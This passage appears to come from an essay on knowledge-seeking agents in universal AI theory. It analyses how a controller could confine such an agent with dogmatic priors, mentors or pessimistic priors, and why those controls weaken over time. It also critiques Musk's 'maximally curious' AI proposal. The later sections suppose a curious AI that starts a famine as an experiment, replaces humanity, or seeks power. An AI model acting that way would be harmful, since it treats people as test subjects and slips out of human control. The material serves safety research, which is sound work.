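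The formula for an action's expected information gain, Σ w(ν) · KL(ν‖ξ), shows how this is possible. The true hypothesis contributes one term of that sum, and the other terms cannot be negative, so

error about the action ≤ expected gain from the action / w(μ)

Suppose the agent ignores a door because it expects to gain at most 0.001 bits from opening it. If the true hypothesis currently has 1% of the weight, the agent's prediction of what lies behind the door is off by at most 0.1 bits. With probability 1, the weight of the true hypothesis does not converge to zero. The agent's error about everything it could try therefore shrinks towards zero as the information it can still gain does, and it ignores an action for good only if it already knows what would happen.

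A reward maximiser can ignore an action for a different reason, which is that it expects a bad result, and the dogmatic prior depends on this. A threat of zero reward has no effect on an agent without a reward input, so a controller would have to threaten it with ignorance instead. The agent would have to believe that departing from the policy leads to a dead end where every percept is the same.

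The theorem requires the favoured policy to keep offering more than some fixed amount of expected information, which it cannot do for ever if the prior's entropy is finite.

### One prior, two agents

In the following example, again with invented numbers, both kinds of agent have the same prior. Each agent is in a room with a one-way door. It assigns a 99% probability to the door leading to a dead end and 1% to it leading to a rich world. The discount is 0.9.

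In the rich world, the reward maximiser would earn 1 per step. In the room it earns 0.1 per step, and in the dead end nothing. Its two options are worth

- staying: 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1
- leaving: 0.01 × 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.1

The agent stays in the room forever. Nothing there gives it evidence about what is behind the door, so it makes the same comparison at every step and gets the same result. A more patient agent would also stay, because a higher discount factor multiplies both values by the same amount.

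For the knowledge seeker, the room contains m facts worth 1 bit each, and it can learn one per step. The first step outside shows which world it is in. That is worth 0.08 bits, the expected gain from checking a belief held with 99% confidence. If the world is rich, it then learns 1 bit per step from the next step onwards, which is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 bits. Leaving is therefore worth

0.08 + 0.01 × 9 ≈ 0.17 bits

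| Agent | Value of staying | Value of leaving now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser, at any time | 1 | 0.1 | Stays |
| Knowledge seeker, 5 facts left | 4.2 bits | 0.17 bits | Stays |
| Knowledge seeker, 1 fact left | 1.15 bits | 0.17 bits | Stays |
| Knowledge seeker, no facts left | 0 bits | 0.17 bits | Leaves |

While the agent still has facts to learn, the value of staying includes the option to leave after learning them. The agent stays for exactly m steps and then goes through the door, even though it still thinks there is a 99% chance that it will never learn anything again.

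This is consistent with another result of Orseau and colleagues, that their agent avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. An agent avoids a trap because of what it would lose by entering. Once it has learned everything in the room, staying there is no better than entering a dead end, so even a small chance of learning something new is worth taking.

If the controller's warning was true, the agent reaches a dead end behind the door and the controller loses a working agent. If the warning was false, the agent is now outside, has gained 6.64 bits from the surprise, and no longer holds its prior belief about the door.

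### Stronger dogma and a longer supply

Suppose the controller strengthens the warning and reduces the rich world's weight from 1% to one in a million. Leaving is then worth about 0.00003 bits. The reward maximiser would stay even for a ten-thousandth of the reward it now gets for staying. The knowledge seeker still leaves on the same step as before, because 0.00003 bits is more than zero.

Even complete certainty would not be enough to keep the agent in. If the agent gave the rich world no weight, leaving and staying would both be worth nothing to it. It would be indifferent, and might wander out by chance, as the AIXIjs agents wandered around mazes they fully understood. The designer would also have to write a rule that breaks ties in favour of staying.

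The strength of the dogma matters much more if the room never quite runs out of knowledge. Waiting one step reduces the value of leaving by a tenth, so the agent stays as long as the room offers more than a tenth of that value, or about 0.017 bits per step. If the agent were sure of the rich world, leaving would be worth 9 bits, and the room would have to offer more than 0.9 bits per step to keep it there. The dogmatic prior therefore cuts the knowledge needed to keep the agent by a factor of about 50. With such a prior, a controller who rewards the agent with knowledge could make a small store last much longer.

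If the room contained only the coin of unknown bias, the agent with the 1% doubt would leave after about 40 tosses, and the agent with the one-in-a-million doubt after about 237,000.

The agent would never leave if new facts kept arriving forever at more than 0.017 bits per step, but an agent with a finite-entropy prior cannot expect this. If the prior's entropy is 500 bits, the agent can expect at most 500/0.017, or about 29,000, steps on which it could learn that much in the room. If the entropy is infinite, there is no such limit, and the agent may always think it possible that there is more to learn there. The new information should still run out eventually in any one world, but the controller can no longer use the prior's entropy to calculate a date by which the agent can be expected to leave.

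### A prior that makes every action equal

Leike and Hutter describe another bad prior, the indifference prior, which could control a knowledge-seeking agent more firmly. It requires an agent that counts only its first m steps. Suppose the agent has two actions, left and right. The designer replaces every world with 2^m equally likely versions, one for each sequence of m coin flips. The sequence determines the steps at which left and right secretly swap effects.

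The agent then expects the same percepts whatever it does. After going left, it may work out whether the actions were swapped on that step, but it learns nothing about whether they will be swapped on the next. All policies have the same expected reward, so AIXI's behaviour depends only on how the designer breaks ties.

Leike and Hutter prove this for agents that maximize reward, but the argument also applies to knowledge-seeking agents. The Shannon agent's score depends only on the percepts it predicts, so all its policies tie as well. The KL agent's policies also tie if its hypotheses are deterministic, because its score then equals the Shannon agent's. The designer could write a tie-breaking rule that sends either agent left on every step, and the agent would follow it for the whole period over which it counts its score.

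This prior lasts because it is so extreme. It divides the weight of the true world by 2^m, where m is the number of steps in the agent's life. This adds m bits to the limit on total prediction error, so the agent never has time to unlearn the prior. Leike and Hutter call the prior unnatural, and an agent that sees no connection between its actions and their results would make a poor researcher. If the designer lengthened the agent's horizon without changing the prior, the agent's indifference would no longer be guaranteed.

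### Probability that goes missing

The calculations so far assume that the agent's probabilities for the next percept add up to 1. Under the Solomonoff prior they can add up to less, because no algorithm can identify in advance all the programs that stop producing output. Someone has to decide what the missing probability means, and the decision affects what the agent does.

An example by Leike and Hutter, from their work on computability, shows how a knowledge seeker can go wrong if the designer ignores the shortfall. There are two hypotheses, each with a weight of one half. Action A produces the percept 0 under one and 1 under the other, but in both cases only with probability 0.1. Otherwise nothing arrives. Action B produces 0 with probability 0.5 under both hypotheses, so it cannot tell them apart. For an entropy-seeking agent that looks one step ahead, the expected scores are

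- A: 2 × 0.05 × log₂ 20 ≈ 0.43
- B: 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5

The agent chooses B and learns nothing. If the designer rescales each action's probabilities to add up to 1, A scores 1 bit and B scores 0, so the agent correctly chooses A.

Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, where death means that no more percepts arrive. They prove that a reward maximiser treats death exactly like a state that gives a reward of 0 for ever. The agent therefore avoids death if its rewards lie between 0 and 1, because death is then the worst outcome, and seeks it if they lie between −1 and 0, because death is then the best. Adding a constant to every reward would not change the behaviour of an agent whose probabilities add up to 1.

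The death reading also produces a lasting bias like the one in the corridors. Suppose one hypothesis predicts a 10% chance of death at each step, and a second is identical but safe. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the first against the second by 0.9, so after 44 steps the odds are about a hundredth of their starting value. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on its actual path goes to zero even if the risk is real, because AIXI can never observe its own death. But if one action is a jump off a cliff, AIXI never tries it and may always believe that the jump would kill it.

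They suggest that negative rewards could be a safety device, since an agent that wants to die might destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that such an agent would also be dangerous, and that it would be hard to give it a safe way to destroy itself.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to a wide class of utility functions, including those of the square and Shannon agents. The probabilities AIXI assigns to possible futures can add up to less than 1, and they propose an alternative reading in which the missing probability represents ignorance. The agent then considers every way of distributing the missing probability over possible futures and judges each policy by the worst case. This worst-case value is given by the Choquet integral, a kind of average that does not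 require probabilities to add up to 1.

For ordinary rewards, the two readings agree if the lowest possible reward is 0, because the worst future then gives no reward, just like death. Otherwise, they can differ. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 per step, and a risky one gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction each time. Each step counts half as much as the one before. On the death reading, always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3. On the ignorance reading, the worst future after the percepts stop still gives 1 per step, the lowest reward in that world. This raises the value of always taking the risky action to 4/3, so the agent prefers it to the safe one.

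The same reversal affects the square agent, whose utility −ξ(e) is always negative. If death counts as 0, this agent would rather die than observe anything, by the argument that Martin and colleagues use for negative rewards. If the missing probability instead means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst case, which is −1 at every missing step, and would try to stay alive. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, but they say that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

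Leike and Hutter rescale a knowledge-seeking agent's predictions to add up to 1, which avoids the choice. Rescaling also removes any chance of death that the shortfall represented, so a designer who wants the agent to account for that risk has to include death explicitly in its hypotheses.

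## Letting a human mentor do the dangerous exploring

More exploration can free an agent from a dogmatic prior, but the agent has to try actions that the prior predicts will be harmful, and some of those predictions may be true. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated, given one assumption about its world. They also designed Mentee, a reward-maximising agent that leaves the exploring to a human mentor. A controller who supplies the mentor can influence which parts of the world the agent investigates, at least while the mentor is in charge.

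### Trying everything

The theorem applies to agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. Rewards and values again lie between 0 and 1. Cohen and colleagues make an assumption they call "No Heaven", which means that whatever the agent does, its value in its actual world eventually stays below some fixed number less than 1. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as such rewards never fill almost all of its horizon.

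The theorem also needs an exact definition of an opportunity. An event is "accessible infinitely often" if there are

- a situation that a computer program could recognise and that keeps recurring for ever
- a computable plan with a fixed number of steps
- a probability ε above zero, such that following the plan from that situation always has at least that chance of causing the event.

For a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, any event either happens or stops being accessible, with probability 1. For a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, the event either happens or stops being accessible in a steady share of the agent's steps.

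Suppose the event is the agent's own destruction. If the agent survives for ever, it must eventually run out of recognisable opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because anything with ordinary abilities in the real world can find a way to destroy itself. They note that psychiatric hospitals consider even a pen enough for a patient to do so. The proof works for any definition of destruction.

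The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent has jumped into a certain pit twice and never jumps again, although it keeps passing the edge. Another computable world behaves exactly like the real one until the third jump, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both worlds because it never makes that jump. In the other world, it could get a value of 1 by jumping whenever it passes the edge, but its actual value stays below 1, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. This contradicts the premise that it is asymptotically optimal in every computable world.

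The agent must therefore jump infinitely often. If each jump has a 5% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 90 jumps is below 1%, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. It bothered him that he might be missing out, but he never tried it, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to.

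AIXI can avoid this fate because it sometimes stops exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a safe action that gives a reward of 0.5 per step and an uncertain one that gives nothing until an unknown date and 1 per step afterwards. The agent starts out 50% sure that the date will never come and 25% sure that it has already come. With a discount of 0.9, trying the uncertain action on the first step raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the date will never come. Another try then has an expected value of at most 0.455, less than the safe action's 0.5, so the agent has good reason to stop.

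### Inq's expeditions

Cohen and colleagues' earlier agent, Inq, is the kind of agent that the theorem threatens. When it explores, it follows "expeditions", which can be of any length. An m-step expedition is the m-step plan with the highest expected information gain. Inq takes the next action of such an expedition with probability

min{ 1/(m²(m+1)), η × expected information gain }

where η is a constant that the designer chooses. It can start a new expedition or continue one that it could have begun up to m − 1 steps earlier, and it decides again at every step whether to go on.

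The cap of 1/(m²(m+1)) keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1 and makes long expeditions rare. Even when there is plenty to learn, the formula guarantees Inq only a 1 in 144 chance of completing a particular two-step expedition, and about a 1 in 76 billion chance for a five-step one. The theorem doesn't specify when the agent would be destroyed, and these odds suggest that it could take a very long time if destruction required a long, unusual sequence of actions.

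Inq's probability of exploring goes to zero, yet it still tries everything infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues illustrate how this is possible by describing an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t. It would explore only about 14 times in its first million steps, but it would never stop exploring. Randomness is essential because no deterministic agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable worlds.

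### Traps the agent cannot foresee

Inq's exploration method comes from the information-seeking agent of Orseau and colleagues, which avoids inescapable traps. This is consistent with the 2020 theorem because that agent avoids only the traps it already believes exist.

As an invented example, suppose an information-seeking agent's future is worth 10 bits. If the agent is 99% sure that a certain tile is a trap, it would lose about 9.9 bits in expectation by stepping on it and learn only 0.08 bits, so it stays away. If it gives an unexplored tile only a 0.1% chance of being a trap, the expected loss is 0.01 bits, and a little new information justifies the step.

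Each such step is reasonable, but the risks add up. After 1,000 tiles with a 0.1% risk each, the agent has a 63% chance of having fallen into a trap. If its beliefs are wrong and the true risk is 20% per tile, it will probably have fallen into one within four tiles.

An agent that falls into a trap can still learn to predict the results of actions it doesn't take, because every action inside a trap has the same result.

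The 2020 theorem does not strictly cover a pure knowledge-seeking agent. Its proof relies on a world that might give the maximum reward forever. This agent's reward is information, and no world can keep supplying information at a constant rate once the agent has learned how it works. But such an agent only explores, so it has at least as many chances to fall into an unknown trap as Inq does.

### How Mentee decides when to defer

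Mentee never explores by itself. It either maximises expected reward under its current beliefs or lets the mentor choose the action. It has one list of hypotheses about the world, which must include the true world, and another about how the mentor behaves, which must include the mentor's true policy. Its prior over each list has finite entropy.

At each step, Mentee does the following:

1. For every length m, it calculates how much it expects to learn about the world and the mentor from m steps under the mentor's control.
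2. It combines these amounts with the same calculations from recent steps, which gives it a chance of completing a stretch of mentoring it has begun.
3. It converts the result into a probability of deferring, and decides at random whether to defer.
4. If the mentor acts, Mentee updates both sets of beliefs. If it acts itself, it updates only its beliefs about the world.

Write V(m,k) for the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of mentoring. The probability of deferring is

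β = Σₘ Σₖ 1/(m²(m+1)) · min{ 1, (η/m) · V(m,k) }

where k runs from 0 to m − 1. Dividing by m turns the expected information into a rate per step. If that rate were the same for every length and had not changed recently, the probability would simply be η times the rate, up to a maximum of 1. With η = 0.1, this gives:

| Expected information per mentored step | Probability of deferring |
|---|---|
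| 10 bits or more | 100% |
| 2 bits | 20% |
| 0.5 bits | 5% |
| 0.1 bits | 1% |

Mentee defers less and less, just as Inq explores less and less, because a prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount to learn. If the expected gain from some length of mentoring kept returning to a fixed positive amount, Mentee would have a fixed chance of deferring for that long each time, and its total expected gain would be infinite. Cohen and colleagues prove that β goes to zero with probability 1.

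They also prove that, if Mentee's horizon is bounded, its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. As Mentee learns what it can from watching the mentor, it comes to predict accurately what would happen if the mentor took over. If that would bring more reward than its own plan, Mentee can act as the mentor would. It may also do better than the mentor, which an agent that only imitates cannot expect to do.

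Mentee can still be ignorant about much of the world when it stops deferring to the mentor. Its expected gain from watching the mentor goes to zero, but the entropy of its beliefs generally does not, because there may be parts of the world that neither of them has ever visited.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of the agent's safety on the whole", because Mentee might generalise badly and destroy itself while pursuing reward. The mentor protects it only from the dangers of deliberate exploration, and only if the mentor is competent. They suggest a pilot as mentor for a flying task, a surgeon for surgery, or an existing AI that people already trust.

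A person could instead watch the agent and block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better if the person can recognise every danger in time, but a mentor doesn't need that ability. For example, a pilot may never perform a certain fatal sequence of manoeuvres just because it is long and unfamiliar, yet be unable to recognise it as fatal if someone else began it.

### A maze with hidden traps

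Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a 10-by-10 AIXIjs maze, with reward dispensers at least five moves from the start. Each tile had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

The experiments compared Mentee with Inq, BayesExp, a Thompson sampling agent and Mentee's own mentor. The Thompson sampling agent picks a world at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that world were real, then picks another. In 2019 tests in mazes without traps, Inq did about as well as BayesExp, and it beat Thompson sampling when the maze was 20 tiles wide.

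Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than all four. The mentor chose 6.7% (±2.5 percentage points) of Mentee's moves. The other three learning agents explored until they fell into traps. Other random seeds gave similar results.

The comparison with those three agents mostly shows the value of knowing where the traps are, because only Mentee had help from someone who knew. Mentee's lead over the mentor is better evidence for the design, because Mentee learned where the dispensers were and went back to them, while the mentor wandered past them.

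The agents' prior also helped, because it made an empty tile, a wall, a dispenser and a trap equally likely at every unknown location. Stepping onto an unknown tile therefore carried at least a one-in-four chance of losing 30 per step, with at most 1 per step to gain, so Mentee had a strong reason to stay on tiles the mentor had shown to be safe. If its prior had made traps seem very unlikely, it might have walked into one while looking for reward.

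### The mentor in BoMAI

BoMAI also leaves exploration to a human mentor, who is separate from the operator in the sealed room. BoMAI defers for whole episodes at a time, which makes its rule simpler than Mentee's:

probability of deferring = min{ 1, η × expected information gain from the episode }

Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of the squares of these probabilities over all episodes is finite. Roughly speaking, the probability must therefore fall faster than 1/√i, where i is the episode number. For instance, if it fell like 1/i^0.6, the mentor would control a little over 600 of the first million episodes.

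They suggest that one mentor could serve many copies of BoMAI, or that a team satisfied with the results could dismiss the mentor, though BoMAI would then no longer be guaranteed to improve.

The mentor can also choose what BoMAI learns early on. BoMAI is safe only if it understands that opening the door ends its rewards, and Cohen and colleagues propose teaching it this during mentor-led episodes. The mentor could open the door several times and let BoMAI observe the zero rewards that follow. Later evidence will not overturn this lesson, because it is true.

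### Objections to the theorem and the remedy

In the forum post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Michael Cohen summarized the practical lesson as "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." A person or some trusted system should explore instead.

Wei Dai asked why the paper recommended mentors rather than Bayes-optimal agents such as AIXI, which can decide that a risk is not worth taking. Cohen replied that how much such an agent explores depends entirely on its prior, and that almost any behaviour is optimal under some prior. AIXI may balance learning and safety better than Inq does, but nothing ensures that it balances them correctly. A mentor could guide it to places where the trade-off is less severe.

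Another commenter argued that real agents don't need to try everything because they know, for example, that the laws of physics won't change tomorrow. Cohen answered that agents are only "pretty sure" of this, and that with more realistic kinds of uncertainty an agent must either give up some knowledge or risk destroying itself. Cohen describes the choice fairly, but in doing so concedes that an agent can survive by leaving some questions unanswered, as people do all the time.

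Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper for the *Alignment Newsletter*, agreed that an agent can avoid every disaster only with help from someone who already knows how. But he thought an agent with a good model of the world could explore safely when it was unsure of the outcome but confident that nothing permanent would go wrong. His example was trying a new food without knowing whether he would like it. Such an agent would not be asymptotically optimal, so the theorem does not rule it out. Its safety would depend on correctly judging which uncertainties are harmless. The information-seeking agent has the same limitation, because it avoids only the traps it believes exist.

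When someone asked what weaker guarantee researchers should aim for, Cohen said there was no really good answer and could suggest only Mentee's guarantee of matching its mentor. The paper compares mentoring to raising a child. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that mistakes are recoverable, like a broken arm rather than a broken neck. By the time they step back, the child should know what is too dangerous to investigate.

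### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Mentee defers to the mentor at random, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn, so it does not always ask for help when its own plan would lead somewhere unfamiliar. Two later designs address this weakness.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, designed an agent that asks its mentor for help when its situation is unlike any it has seen before. They measure the similarity between situations as a distance, and assume that what the agent learned in one situation becomes less reliable in another as the distance between them grows. Without an assumption like this or outside help, the agent faces their "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell beforehand which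 is which.

Plaut and colleagues also set a stricter standard than Mentee's guarantee, which, like asymptotic optimality, measures performance only from the agent's current position, even if the agent has already ruined its prospects. They compare their agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and acts independently from then on. They prove that the agent's average shortfall per step and its rate of asking for help both go to zero.

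The shortfall may take a long time to disappear. For situations described by n numbers, the bound on the total shortfall after T steps grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 3% of the number of steps when n is 1, and 53% when n is 10.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) instead makes a version of AIXI pessimistic about anything new. The agent's actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a novel plan and much to lose.

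A mentor takes over in two cases. The first is when the agent's best available plan has an expected value of −1 or less. For example, if L is 100 and the best plan has a 2% chance of bringing −100 forever and otherwise brings 0.9 per step, its expected value is 0.98 × 0.9 − 0.02 × 100 ≈ −1.1. The second is a random hand-over for exploration, which begins with probability t^(−1/3) at step t. These hand-overs slowly get longer over time.

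With a discount of 0.9, these random hand-overs would leave mentors in control about 19% of the time around the millionth step, and 3% around the billionth. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent performs nearly as well as its best mentor, or better, on all but about T^(2/3) of its first T steps. As with Mentee, the comparison starts from the agent's current position.

Their safety result most directly addresses the gap in Mentee. If an event is simple enough for a short computer program to recognise, the agent will not cause it while acting for itself unless it has already happened under a mentor's control. This covers a broad class of accidents, but not those that would take a long program to describe. It also gives no protection against repeating an event that a mentor has already caused by mistake.

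### When the mentor has nothing left to show

A controller's influence through a mentor is greatest at the start and then fades by design. In Mentee and BoMAI, how fast it fades depends on how much the agent expects to learn from mentoring, so an overconfident agent would hardly ask for help. If Mentee were 99% sure of a single hypothesis about both the world and the mentor, and split the remaining 1% among a few others, it could expect to learn only about a tenth of a bit from mentoring. With η = 0.1, it would defer to the mentor on fewer than one step in a hundred, even if the hypothesis were false and it was about to enter a trap.

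Less supervision is acceptable for Mentee partly because it maximises reward. Once it knows a good way to earn reward, it often has reason to stay in familiar situations. A knowledge-seeking agent seeks out unfamiliar situations because it has nothing more to learn from familiar ones.

Suppose a world holds 100 bits of knowledge. The agent can learn 60 of them on routes the mentor uses, and the other 40 only on routes the mentor avoids as dangerous. The agent defers to the mentor by Mentee's rule but seeks knowledge whenever it chooses for itself. At first, the mentor often leads it along the safe routes. As those 60 bits run out, the agent expects to learn less from the mentor and defers less often. Eventually it makes nearly all its own choices, and the only knowledge left to seek is on the dangerous routes.

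The Golden Handcuffs would not control this agent either, because the threat of low reward does not affect it. A controller could instead impose a fixed rule that the mentor takes over in every unfamiliar situation. The agent would then make discoveries only under supervision, and the mentor's workload would not fall while there was anything new to find.

Kosoy's 2019 agent follows a stricter rule. According to Cohen and colleagues, it takes an action in a given situation only if it has already seen the mentor take that action there. This rule would permanently keep a knowledge-seeking agent off the dangerous routes, provided the mentor never used them. But the agent could only repeat what the mentor had done, and would usually learn little from the result.

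## The proposal to make AI maximally curious

When Elon Musk presented his new company xAI in July 2023, he said that the safest AI would be one that is as curious as possible, because it would want humanity to continue. If he is right, a controller would have much less need to reward such an agent, confine it, shape its beliefs or give it a mentor, since its own goal would lead it to protect people.

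### Musk's argument

Shin (2023) reported in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* that Musk described xAI's aim as building a general AI whose purpose is to understand the universe. Musk expected it to spare people because "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He said that all the other planets, moons and asteroids together are probably less interesting than humanity.

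Musk also had reasons for not teaching the AI morality instead. The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, quotes him asking whose morality the programmers would choose. Musk also worried about the "Waluigi effect", named after the villainous double of the video-game character Luigi, in which a small push turns an AI that has been taught to be good into the opposite. Alexander doubts that this happens much, since OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard against praising Nazis and he has never seen it start doing so. He adds that if such reversals did happen, a curious AI could reverse too, and might then prefer moon dust to more interesting things such as cities.

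Musk called curiosity "the best thing I can come up with", so he offered it as a bet rather than a proof. The bet pays off only if all of the following are true:

- Training can give an AI a lasting desire to understand the universe.
- People teach the AI more than anything it could put in their place.
- The AI learns most from people by letting them live well.
- This stays true however much the AI has already learned.

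### What Musk and SpaceX have said since

Musk was still uncertain around the launch of xAI's model Grok 4 in July 2025, when he said that AI would "most likely" be good for humanity and that he would want to be there to see it even if it was not (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that SpaceX's filing for its share offering repeatedly describes xAI's mission as developing "truth-seeking artificial intelligence". TechRepublic's *Historic SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink, AI, and Mars Ambitions* quotes another passage, in which AI helps SpaceX "to understand the true nature of the universe". Neither phrase describes curiosity as a safety measure.

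Musk still argues for making AI curious. In February 2026 he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that an AI trying to understand the universe has to be curious and exist, so it should want more intelligence, and more kinds of it, to spread. He said it should also want to find out where humanity will go. He repeated the argument in an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson that aired in October. According to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), he said that a curious AI might prefer to see people keep developing and settle several planets.

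He told Patel that it would be "foolish" to expect people to stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are. He therefore relies on curiosity instead of control, and it has to work without anyone correcting it later.

Musk has also described a different approach, in which the AI learns from human examples and doesn't need to be curious. In August 2026 he told SpaceX staff that Grok would learn from their work, as part of an effort to align it with people, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026).

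### What counts as curiosity

"Curious", "truth-seeking" and "understanding the universe" could describe several goals, and each would put people at risk in a different way.

| Goal | What the AI values | Why this may not protect people |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | Making few errors | An empty world is easier to be right about |
| Surprise | Improbable percepts | Random noise is less predictable than people |
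| Information gain | Changes in its beliefs | A harmful experiment can be as informative as a harmless one |
| Human-like curiosity | What fascinates people | Wars and disasters fascinate people too |

The first goal is the easiest to criticize. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, points out that "where will humanity go?" is simplest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". Alexander imagines an AI that empties the solar system because it wants to know the position of every atom there. This objection doesn't apply to an agent that values information gain, because emptying the solar system would leave it with less to learn.

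The entropy-seeking agent has the second goal, and it prefers static to anything people do. Alexander expects that, for most formal definitions of curiosity, something boring will also satisfy the definition better than people do.

Giving an AI human-like curiosity would be difficult because people's curiosity depends on what they care about. Alexander imagines that the least predictable thing about people turns out to be how their fingerprints form, while their food culture follows simply from a few taste receptors. An AI without human interests might then grow fingers in vats and feed everyone sludge. To prevent this, its designers would have to specify what people find worth knowing and why, which is close to the problem of specifying morality that Musk hoped to avoid.

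Information gain therefore gives his argument its best chance.

### More interesting than rocks

Musk compares humanity with the solar system as it is now, but Patel objected that an AI could turn Earth into something more interesting than people. Alexander had made a similar point, suggesting that an AI that had studied humans for a thousand years might start to find the idea of creating intelligent lizard-people attractive.

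Musk answered that eliminating humanity would free only enough material for a tiny increase in the number of robots. He said that extra copies of the same robot are not very interesting and that the AI would "lose the information associated with humanity". The theory supports part of this. A second observation of a known fact has no value to the agent, so it would learn little more from a million identical robots than from one. Sparing people might also require few resources, since Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

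But Mowshowitz asks why the AI wouldn't make its robots different from one another. A maximiser compares people with the most informative thing it could build from the same resources, so it isn't enough for people to be "more interesting than rocks". Nobody knows what the best alternative would be, so nobody can say that people would be more informative.

How much an AI would give up by leaving Earth's resources alone also depends on timing. They are a negligible share of the resources available to an AI that has spread through the solar system, but nearly all of those available to one that is just starting out. An agent that discounts the future gives the most weight to those early steps.

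Patel also pointed out that humans try to understand the universe but are not expanding the territory of chimpanzees. Musk replied that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have created protected zones for them. This is weak evidence for his proposal, because people also protect animals out of compassion, which a pure knowledge seeker lacks. Musk then said he would tell Grok not to forget to expand human consciousness. An AI that followed that instruction would have a second goal, and that goal, rather than curiosity, would protect humans.

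### Watching people or experimenting on them

Alexander notes that scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this usually turns out badly for the flies. He suggests that a curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group.

A knowledge-seeking agent may not be able to learn everything it wants to know by watching. Suppose it considers two equally likely hypotheses about a town. They make the same predictions while food is plentiful, but one predicts that people would share in a famine and the other that they would fight. The agent could watch the well-fed town for a century without learning which is right, but it would gain 1 bit of information by causing a famine and observing how people respond.

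The example would work just as well with a cure for a disease, if the agent didn't know how people would respond to living longer. An agent that seeks information gain is indifferent to whether an experiment helps or hurts, so it would choose the famine or the cure depending on which is more informative.

Musk's side can fairly reply that killing everyone would permanently prevent an agent from answering any questions it might later have about people. A knowledge seeker has the same reason to avoid this as it has to avoid traps. It might also leave some people undisturbed, since people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment.

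But this reasoning protects only a sample of people, which could be small. If the agent wants to know what share of people would act in a certain way, and treats people as independent random draws, studying ten thousand of them would give the answer to within about one percentage point. Studying all eight billion would add only about 10 bits, because the agent would learn less from each extra person. The sample might have to be much larger in practice, since the agent may have many questions, including some about rare individuals, but the reasoning still doesn't require everyone to survive.

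Alexander predicts that the AI would scan people, destroy the originals and study simulations instead. In the theory, however, an ideal agent could work out the result of any simulation from the scan, so it would value only the scan. For a real system with limited computing power, simulations could replace much of the work of watching people, but they would repeat any mistakes in the underlying model. The system would still need to observe real people to find those mistakes, at least until it was confident in the model.

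### When people become predictable

Scientists have sometimes built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. According to Alexander, they went back to other experiments once they had found out.

A curious AI's interest in people could fade in the same way, since what the agent can learn from any one source tends to shrink. Suppose it would learn 64 bits from watching humanity in the first year, 32 in the second, and half as much each year as the year before. Suppose also that it would learn a steady 3 bits a year from whatever it could build in humanity's place. The agent would keep people for five years and replace them in the sixth, when it would learn only 2 bits from them.

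The outcome would be different if people kept producing something new. The agent would keep people for as long as the yearly figure stayed at 4 bits or more. Musk seems to have this in mind when he says the AI will want to see how humanity develops.

Whether new people count as something new depends on the agent's hypotheses, as it does for coin tosses. If the agent knows that 30% of people have a certain trait and treats each birth as a fresh random draw, the next baby's trait teaches it nothing. If its hypotheses treat each baby's traits as fixed facts about the world, the same observation gives it 0.88 bits of information. So a designer who wanted the agent to stay interested in people would have to choose hypotheses under which new people are informative, and the instruction to "be maximally curious" doesn't specify which hypotheses to choose.

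### Curiosity and power

An agent whose goal is to keep learning may also try to preserve its future options. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues that curiosity alone can produce power-seeking, even in an AI scientist that seeks only the truth.

They rely on a measure called empowerment, which is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what happens next. In a room with four doors to four different places, an agent that can choose any door has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If all four doors lead into the same corridor, it has none.

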